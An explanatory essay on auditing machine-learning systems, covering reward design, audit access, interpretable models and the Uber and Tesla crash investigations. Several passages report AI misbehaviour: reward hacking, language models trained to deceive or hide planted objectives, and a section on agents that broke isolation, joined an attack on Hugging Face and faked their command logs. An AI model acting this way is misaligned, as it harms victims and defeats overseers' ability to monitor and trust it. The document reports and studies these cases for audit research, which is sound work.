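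The reward takes the place of the label, and it can be as poor a proxy as medical costs were for illness. Suppose driving software earns one point for every ten seconds it saves and loses 1,000 points for a collision. A risky merge that saves 20 seconds changes the expected score by 2 − 1,000p points, where p is the probability of a collision. The merge therefore raises the expected score whenever p is below 1 in 500. If the penalty is 100,000 points, the limit is 1 in 50,000. An auditor can calculate this limit before training starts and ask who chose the penalty.

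An auditor can't tell from the reward whether the software will find an unintended way to earn points, known as reward hacking. The consequences may extend beyond the task. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which training language models on reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. To catch such behaviour, the auditor has to watch what high-scoring versions of the software do and compare it with what the designers wanted.

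The simulator determines which situations the software can encounter. If simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching car, "someone is in the road" and "the road will soon be clear" always go together. Slowing down then delays the car without preventing any collisions. This is the two-column problem again, but here a programmer built it into the simulator.

Engineers can adjust a simulator until it matches real recordings, but several versions may match equally well. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate of infections, which is the daily transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two both give growth of 0.2 a day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the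 first case and about 5% in the second. A traffic simulator can likewise reproduce how people responded to human drivers and still be wrong about how they will respond to new driving software. An auditor can vary the simulator's settings and check whether the software still drives safely, but she can do this only for settings she knows are uncertain.

Training logs show which situations came up and how often. To make a run repeatable, the developer has to keep the versions of the simulator and reward as well as the usual seeds and checkpoints. Even then, an auditor who removes one simulated drive can't reuse the logs of later drives, as they could reuse the remaining records after removing one loan. The later drives depended on what the software had learned from the removed one, so the auditor has to run the simulation again from that point.

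Developers can also combine the two approaches by training software on recordings of human drivers and then improving it in simulation. An auditor can inspect the recordings like any other dataset, but the second stage may change what the software learned from them. She therefore needs copies of the software from before and after that stage to run on the same scenes. How much of the driving the second stage affects depends partly on whether the software is modular or end-to-end. The scenes should come from real roads or a separate simulator, since a test in the training simulator would share its mistakes. But if the software brakes or turns where the original driver didn't, the other people in a real recording can't react to the change.

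## What does access to the model add, and can an audit be misled?

To trace a decision or test a model for hidden traits, an auditor needs the model's parameters, its training data or copies of the model saved during training. Outside auditors rarely get all of this, because companies worry about exposing trade secrets and personal data. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, and with white-box access she also sees the model's internal values. In practice, access comes in more levels than these two.

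| What the auditor gets | Example from the bank | What she can test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | "Lend" or "refuse" | Approval gaps between groups, and which changes of input reverse a decision |
| Scores | A 38% predicted risk of default | How close a case was to the cut-off |
| Internal values | The numbers a network computes between input and score | Whether an answer fits its input, and signs of a known trait |
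| Weights | The fitted parameters, on her own computer | Any answer, by recomputing it, with no limit on queries |
| Training data and code | The 6,400 loans and the training procedure | Influence scores, and the effect of retraining without some examples |

### Three audits with different needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each of these resources helps an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could use, how many queries the probe received and how many parameters the probe had.

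The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested them on 253 others, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to scores and internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

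Data matter most here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Her main problem is sampling error. Suppose the bank's true approval rates are 70% and 40%, and she tests n applicants from each group. The standard error of her estimated gap is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n),

or 9.5 percentage points for n = 50 and 0.95 points for n = 5,000. Looking inside the model while it scores the same 50 people does little to reduce this error. Computing power helped because the probe had to learn how to turn queries into an estimate. That benefit may be smaller in a real audit, since an auditor can subtract two averages without training a network.

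In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the substitution hard to detect, they used the closest input that led to the opposite decision with similar confidence. When the probes received only decisions, their AUC for telling manipulated answers from honest ones stayed at about 0.50, the level of guessing, however many queries they had. On average, adding the score raised the AUC by 0.08, the layer of internal values closest to the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

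The lending model shows why an auditor needs more than decisions. Suppose the auditor submits the applicant with debts at 50% of her income, but the bank secretly scores someone with debts at 40%. The model returns a risk of 29% and the bank reports "lend". The auditor can't tell from that answer that anything is wrong unless she already knows the rule. If she has the parameters, she can calculate that the risk should have been 38%. In a neural network, the first layer's values still depend closely on the input, so they may show that the bank scored a different applicant.

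Even so, the average gains bring the AUC to only about 0.69. The imaginary developer also handed over genuine internal values for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues argue that values from many layers are harder to fake than one answer, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to catch a developer who tried to fake them.

For the third task, they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then had to judge whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and reply but not the instruction. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal values, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and values from the layer closest to the output, and 0.98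 with 3,000 transcripts and values from that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These results varied with the model and even more with the type of lie. With only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for a model from Mistral. With all the data and layers, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on other types, such as denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts often made this drop larger, perhaps because the probes learned signs of the instruction to deceive. Auditors rarely know what kind of lie to expect, so they would probably get results closer to 0.67.

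Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide on access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. A company that refuses to share internal values could offer more queries instead. This is a reasonable trade when the audit is measuring an approval gap, but not when it is checking for manipulated answers, because no number of queries made up for seeing only decisions in that task. Two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems.

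### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the public interface did not. This is direct evidence that deeper access can help, but it comes from a single game. It also doesn't show whether the successful team needed the weights, the data or both.

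Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. It needed no access to the audited model's internal values.

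White-box tools helped less. On one group of easier-to-audit models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A tool that pushed the internal values towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent sometimes underused its tools or failed to separate useful evidence from noise. Human experts might have done better with the same access. None of the tools searched the training data, so these results do not contradict those of the auditing game.

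### When the audited company controls the evidence

A company can mislead an auditor by selecting favourable records, by answering test queries differently from real ones, or by handing over a different model from the one it uses. The auditor can guard against the first by choosing the sample herself. She can check for the other two by collecting decision letters from real applicants and seeing whether the model gives the same decisions for those applicants.

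An explanation can also mislead. Companies may explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the imitation can make the same predictions for different reasons. She thinks this misled ProPublica about COMPAS, the risk score used in bail decisions. The journalists fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, although COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Her objection does not affect the difference in error rates, which can be measured without imitating the score. A company could exploit the same weakness by publishing whichever imitation makes its model look least objectionable.

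The number of tests matters too. If a bank can keep adding test cases until it passes, it may pass by luck. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a stopping rule that the auditor sets beforehand. She chooses a tolerance δ for the approval gap, tests applicants one at a time, and updates

Λ = log (highest likelihood of the results with a gap above δ / highest likelihood with a gap of δ or less).

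She reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper limit and compliance if it falls below a lower one. If she runs out of queries first, the audit is inconclusive. Suppose δ is 10 percentage points, and the model approves 35 of 50 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B. The best-fitting pair of approval rates with a gap larger than δ makes these results about 8 times as likely as the best-fitting pair within δ, so Λ is about 8. If her upper limit is 20, she has to continue. With 100 applicants from each group and the same approval rates, Λ is about 65, and she can stop and report a violation.

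Audits were often inconclusive when a model's gap was close to the tolerance. Using scores sometimes gave a faster result, but a test of average scores does not measure exactly the same thing as a test of decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error guarantees for their limits, and their conclusions apply only to the pool of cases from which the auditor draws. The method also assumes a fixed model, so it offers no protection if the bank uses another model for real customers.

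Auditors may also need proof that the training records are genuine, which disclosure laws alone do not provide. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) introduces FG-Trac, software that logs when and how a training run uses each example. FG-Trac hashes every log entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. It publishes that final hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. If anyone later changes a log entry, the log's final hash will no longer match the published one. To prove that one entry among 6,400 belongs to the log, the developer has to reveal only that entry and about 13 hashes, so the other borrowers' records stay private.

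On a small image classifier, the logging added less than 2% to training time and barely changed accuracy. Each pass through the data took 2.5 times as long on one set of brain scans and 2.9 times as long on another.

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the entries since publication, but not that they were complete or true to begin with. FG-Trac assumes that the operator does not bypass or suppress the logging. A developer who secretly trained on extra data could therefore still produce a valid record. The researchers suggest secure hardware to make this harder. For the three-parameter lending model, an auditor can more simply retrain it on the logged loans and see whether she gets the same weights.

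### Models simple enough to read

Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can read, so that nobody has to rely on a separate explanation. She argues that complex models are often no more accurate when the data are a table of meaningful columns, such as age or income. Her best-known example is a model with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years in these cases:

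- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long list of factors also leaves more room for mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

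An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

(share of wrong predictions) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching for the best short list can take a lot of computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data, reports much longer training times for methods designed to produce very small models.

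Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Lending is a good candidate for either rule. COMPAS is a less perfect example than it seems. Human experts designed it, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

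Other evidence from tabular data is fairly favourable to her view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using readable ones was limited.

Camera images are harder because a single pixel means little by itself, so a short rule about a few pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, sound and text, and that readability has to mean something different there. They recommend networks that support a prediction by comparing the image with known examples, and say that these can match the accuracy of ordinary networks on difficult benchmarks. A person can inspect the comparison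 but can't follow the whole calculation. However, *Transparent AI* (2025) notes that readable models may lose more accuracy when data have many dimensions and complex relationships.

Rudin and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a case where opacity would be a problem even if the cars were very reliable, because a fault in the vision system could cause a crash that no one could explain. A readable planning rule would only partly help investigators, since the error might be in the network that detects pedestrians.

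### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues say that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and that only one outside investigation took place. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes that investigation's findings and terms. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

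The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven questions agreed in advance. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. At OpenAI's request, they also asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the full extent of the security breach, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

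OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about the training and use of the main model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what is noted in the report, but readers can't check this.

Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of limited access, and METR's report confirms the restrictions they list. According to the report, the investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice to work with more data.

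The extra visits gave the team more transcripts. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Auditors can use the same check whenever two separate records cover the same events.

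The agents had also tampered with the evidence, faking the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out others. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of their actions. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected it.

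METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The team could reconstruct much of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not why training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

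## What can investigators reconstruct after a self-driving car crashes?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, at about 45 mph while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, had far more evidence than most auditors of learned systems get, because the car had stored its sensor data, the software's classifications and plans, and video of the employee.

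### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where each object would go and planned the car's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software recorded about the woman.

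| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
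| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software recorded an emergency for the first time. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The employee took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

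Because Uber supplied these data, the investigators checked its figures for the car's motion against those in Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They could not check Uber's record of what kind of object the car had detected, because Volvo's detection systems were switched off and no other device had recorded it.

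### Three design rules

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The class supplied a likely goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane will usually continue along that lane. The earlier positions showed which way the object was moving, but whenever the class changed, the software discarded them and started again. If the new class was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

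A rough calculation, which is not NTSB's, suggests that a straight line through two of the woman's recorded positions would have predicted the danger almost four seconds before impact. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which by NTSB's measurements begins about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. In the log, she is first partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

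Under another rule, the software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Otherwise, they got no goal. It could still use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so it assigned her the goals of a vehicle or a bicycle, or no goal.

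The last rule delayed hard braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car had to brake harder than 7 m/s², or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. The software then held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that it could check whether the danger was real and the employee could take over. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. However, the software did not warn the employee when the second began. If braking within these limits still could not prevent the collision when the second ended, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking fully to soften the impact.

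### When the car had to start braking

The stated limits are enough to calculate the latest moment at which the car could have started braking and still stopped in time. This calculation is also not NTSB's, and it assumes a constant speed of 45 mph (20.1 m/s) until braking begins.

At 5 m/s³, the braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full strength of 7 m/s². In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers

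20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.9 metres.

It then stops from the remaining 15.2 m/s in

15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres.

The total is 42.4 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking about that long before impact. It had detected the woman 3.5 seconds before that deadline. But at the deadline it classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so it did not brake.

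Even if the system had not suppressed braking for one second, the car would have hit her. When the suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more at that point. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which moves the last moment when braking could have stopped the car in time from 2.1 to 1.6 seconds before impact. With the higher limit, braking from 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

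Volvo's own emergency braking did not have Uber's restrictions, but Uber's system automatically switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but NTSB also cites a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, in which the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

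Uber changed all three rules before it resumed road tests in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It also braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph.

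### The employee and the company

Video from inside the car shows that the employee spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away, during an earlier lap on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

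She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that, just before the crash, she had been using the tablet on which employees noted unusual events. The tablet's data show that she last touched it 19 minutes earlier. Investigators could reject her account because several separate records contradicted it.

The video from the front of the car was easier to misread, because investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than it suggests. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. In a police test, however, an officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concludes that an attentive employee would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

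Uber had given this employee a difficult job with little supervision. It put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then only one. Managers rarely checked the cabin videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Through these checks, they caught 18 employees breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this employee's videos before the crash.

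The company also had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and employees told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. Employee training covered these pedestrians too, but the software still had no goal for them.

NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the employee was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road and the system. It also lists several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Uber's lack of measures against the inattention that reliable automation tends to encourage, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of tests. It does not list the classifier. NTSB reasons that an experimental system is bound to fail sometimes, so safety depends on whatever catches the failure. Kroll recommends this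 kind of review, in which people have to answer for their decision to rely on a tool. It leads to useful changes, but it doesn't require anyone to find out why the tool failed.

### Why did the classes keep changing?

The rejected loan applicant wanted to know what had happened in her case, what would have changed the outcome, and why the model had learned to respond that way. For the Tempe crash, the record shows what happened in great detail, down to the software version. The design rules explain why the car did not brake for an object with those classes.

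The simulations partly show what would have changed the outcome. Volvo varied the woman's walk but tested its own braking system, not Uber's. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. It reported that this version classed her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had captured enough information to recognise her. But the newer version differed from the old one in several ways, so the result does not show which change made it recognise her. Uber's engineers also knew the scene by then, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other scenes.

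Neither simulation tested the software version that was driving that night on an altered scene, so they can't show whether that version would have classified her as a pedestrian without the bicycle, for example, or in daylight.

One reason NTSB gives for the software never classing her as a pedestrian is that she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. This explanation is not convincing. The same document describes how the software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to class people there as pedestrians. A missing goal can explain a wrong prediction about where someone will walk, but not why the software took her for a vehicle. The analysis in NTSB's final report separates the two problems more clearly, stating that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk. Its only comment on the failure to identify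 her is that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

Neither document traces the changing classifications to the training data or to anything inside the classifier. Perhaps the training data included few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, or the bicycle's frame made her outline look like part of a vehicle. An auditor with the training data and the old classifier could test these explanations by adding or removing examples and retraining, as with the recession loans. The NTSB didn't need such tests to make its safety recommendations, but why the model learned to respond this way is still unknown.

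### The truck in Florida

The record of an earlier crash contained much less. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver was supposed to supervise. It hit the trailer at 74 mph without braking.

NTSB received values for 53 variables and information on 42 types of error message, covering the 42 hours before the crash. None of this indicated that the car had detected the truck as either a moving vehicle or a stationary object. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but the images came from an earlier, unrelated event. No commercial tool could read the data, so NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret them.

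According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, an NTSB staff member told a meeting in September 2017 that the data showed the car had not detected the truck but were "not sufficient to let us know why". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the evidence in the written report. The article also claims that the car could not tell the truck from the sky. That may well be what happened, but the quotation makes it hard to accept as a finding, and investigators had no image of the truck to test it with.

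The NTSB explains the failure by concluding that nobody had designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. American regulators asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. This is a good reason not to rely on such a system at junctions. But the car's emergency braking could also respond to an object it didn't recognise as a vehicle, provided both the camera and the radar detected it. The published data don't show whether both missed the truck or only one did.

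The record of the driver is more complete. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and followed six with a chime. He last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, to set the speed to 74 mph. Both drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. But a steering wheel sensor measures only whether someone is holding the wheel, so unlike the video from Tempe, it can't show where a driver was looking.

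NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, caused by relying too much on the automation. The system's design contributed because it let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. Later that year, Tesla shortened the time before the warnings. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla with Autopilot on drove under a semitrailer and its driver also died.

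### Modular and end-to-end software

Investigators could reconstruct so much in Tempe partly because Uber's software was modular. Separate stages detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and planned the car's response. Each stage had to pass its result to the next in a fixed form. Engineers had given these results names people can understand, such as "bicycle" or "left lane", so the log could list them in order. Investigators could see that the radar had detected the woman in good time and that the trouble began when the software classified her and predicted her path.

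An end-to-end system uses one learned model to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. Training determines what the model's intermediate values represent, and none of them has to represent a bicycle. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* raised this problem in 2016. By then, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia had demonstrated a car that relied entirely on deep learning. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of a company working on automated taxis, told the magazine that such a system would be difficult to interrogate because its output is "a fairly inscrutable function" of its input.

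If an end-to-end system had been driving in Tempe, its log might have contained the sensor data, the car's speed and the commands to the brakes. Investigators would have known that the car did not brake for the woman, but not whether the model had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted her path wrongly, which are faults that need different repairs.

The two designs are more similar than they may seem. Developers can train an end-to-end model to produce extra outputs, such as a map of nearby people and vehicles. Investigators can read these outputs, although the model may not use them when it steers. A modular system can also contain neural networks, and naming a network's output does not explain how the network produced it. The Tempe log shows which stage went wrong but does not explain why.

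### Running the scene again

An investigator who has the exact software and the stored sensor data can replay the crash. She first runs the recording unchanged and checks that the software produces the same outputs as on the road. If it doesn't, she may have the wrong version, or the result may depend on small differences in timing that the car did not record. She then changes one thing at a time. For Tempe, she could have tried these replays on the version that was driving that night:

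| Change | What it would suggest if the software then planned to brake in time |
|---|---|
| Set the class to "pedestrian" throughout | The later stages could have coped if the class had been right |
| Keep earlier positions when the class changes | Discarding them was enough to cause the failure |
| Erase the bicycle from the sensor data | The bicycle had confused the classifier |
| Add a crosswalk to the map | The rule about crosswalks mattered, directly or indirectly |

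The first two replays need modular software, because the investigator must change a value passed between two stages. The others would also work with an end-to-end model. This makes replay especially valuable when the log has no named steps. Several changes may each be enough to prevent the crash, just as several could each have gotten the applicant her loan.

Erasing a bicycle from a recording can leave gaps or odd edges that never occur in real sensor data, and the software may respond to those. An investigator can reduce this risk by making several versions of the same edit, or by staging the scene on a test track with and without a bicycle. A recording also stops being accurate once the car behaves differently. If the software brakes at four seconds, the sensor data should show the woman from a slower car, so a simulator has to generate the rest of the scene. The simulation also requires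 an assumption about how she would have reacted to the slowing car. Volvo's 20 variations did not test her reaction, because in each of them she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

Replay can show what the classifier responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. If erasing the bicycle from the replay stopped the classification from changing, the investigator would know where to look in the training data.

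In Florida, the car had kept no images of the truck, so there was nothing to replay.

### When the model writes its own reasons

Some driving models from 2025 and 2026 produce a written reason along with a planned path, such as "slowing because a pedestrian is crossing". In 2016, MIT Technology Review reported that Toyota was already funding work at MIT on ways for automated cars to explain their actions afterwards. Issues in Science and Technology also mentions a Toyota project called "the car can explain".

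Written reasons for a car's decisions could provide some of the readable steps that an end-to-end model lacks. But a model can learn to write sentences that suit a scene without using them to drive. Rudin's objection to simple imitations of complex models applies here too, because an explanation can match a decision and still give the wrong reasons for it. A sentence written after the model has chosen a path can't have influenced that choice, and an investigator has to test whether one written earlier did.

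An investigator can test the model's written explanations by replaying the scene with changes. If the model's explanation was that it slowed for a pedestrian, she can remove the pedestrian. If the car slows just as much, the pedestrian was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. She can also keep the scene unchanged and replace the explanation with "the road is clear" before the model plans its path. If the path never changes in such tests, the sentences probably don't affect the model's driving. She has to repeat both tests on many scenes, because the sentences may matter in some and not in others.

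An accurate description of what the software computed may still be wrong about what was happening on the road. In the Tempe crash, the log correctly recorded that the software planned its path around a "bicycle" in the left lane while the woman was walking into the car's lane.

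## Who holds the crash record, and who may see it?

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber gave them the car's log. Often only the manufacturer can easily read such a log, and anyone else who wants to know what the software did may have to go to court.

### What the car records

A car can keep several records of the same crash. The oldest type is the event data recorder, a small memory that saves speed, pedal use and airbag deployment. American rules require at least five seconds of data from before the crash. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds in later models. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, and under a 2015 federal law the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee.

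An automated-driving recorder stores who was in control and when. Sensor and software logs contain far more, including camera images, detected objects and planned paths.

| Record | Contents | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What it shows about the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Locked in memory after an airbag deploys | Anyone with the tool and permission | How the car moved, but not what the software detected |
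| Recorder for automated driving | Times when the system started, stopped or asked the driver to take over | At least 2,500 entries under UN rules | Anyone entitled under national law, through a standard interface | Who was in control |
| Sensor and software logs | Images, detections, planned paths, system states | Until someone deletes them or new data overwrite them | Mainly the manufacturer | Which step went wrong, if the software has readable steps |

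Only the last of these can help explain the software's behavior, though even a detailed log of the Tempe crash did not show why the software misjudged the scene.

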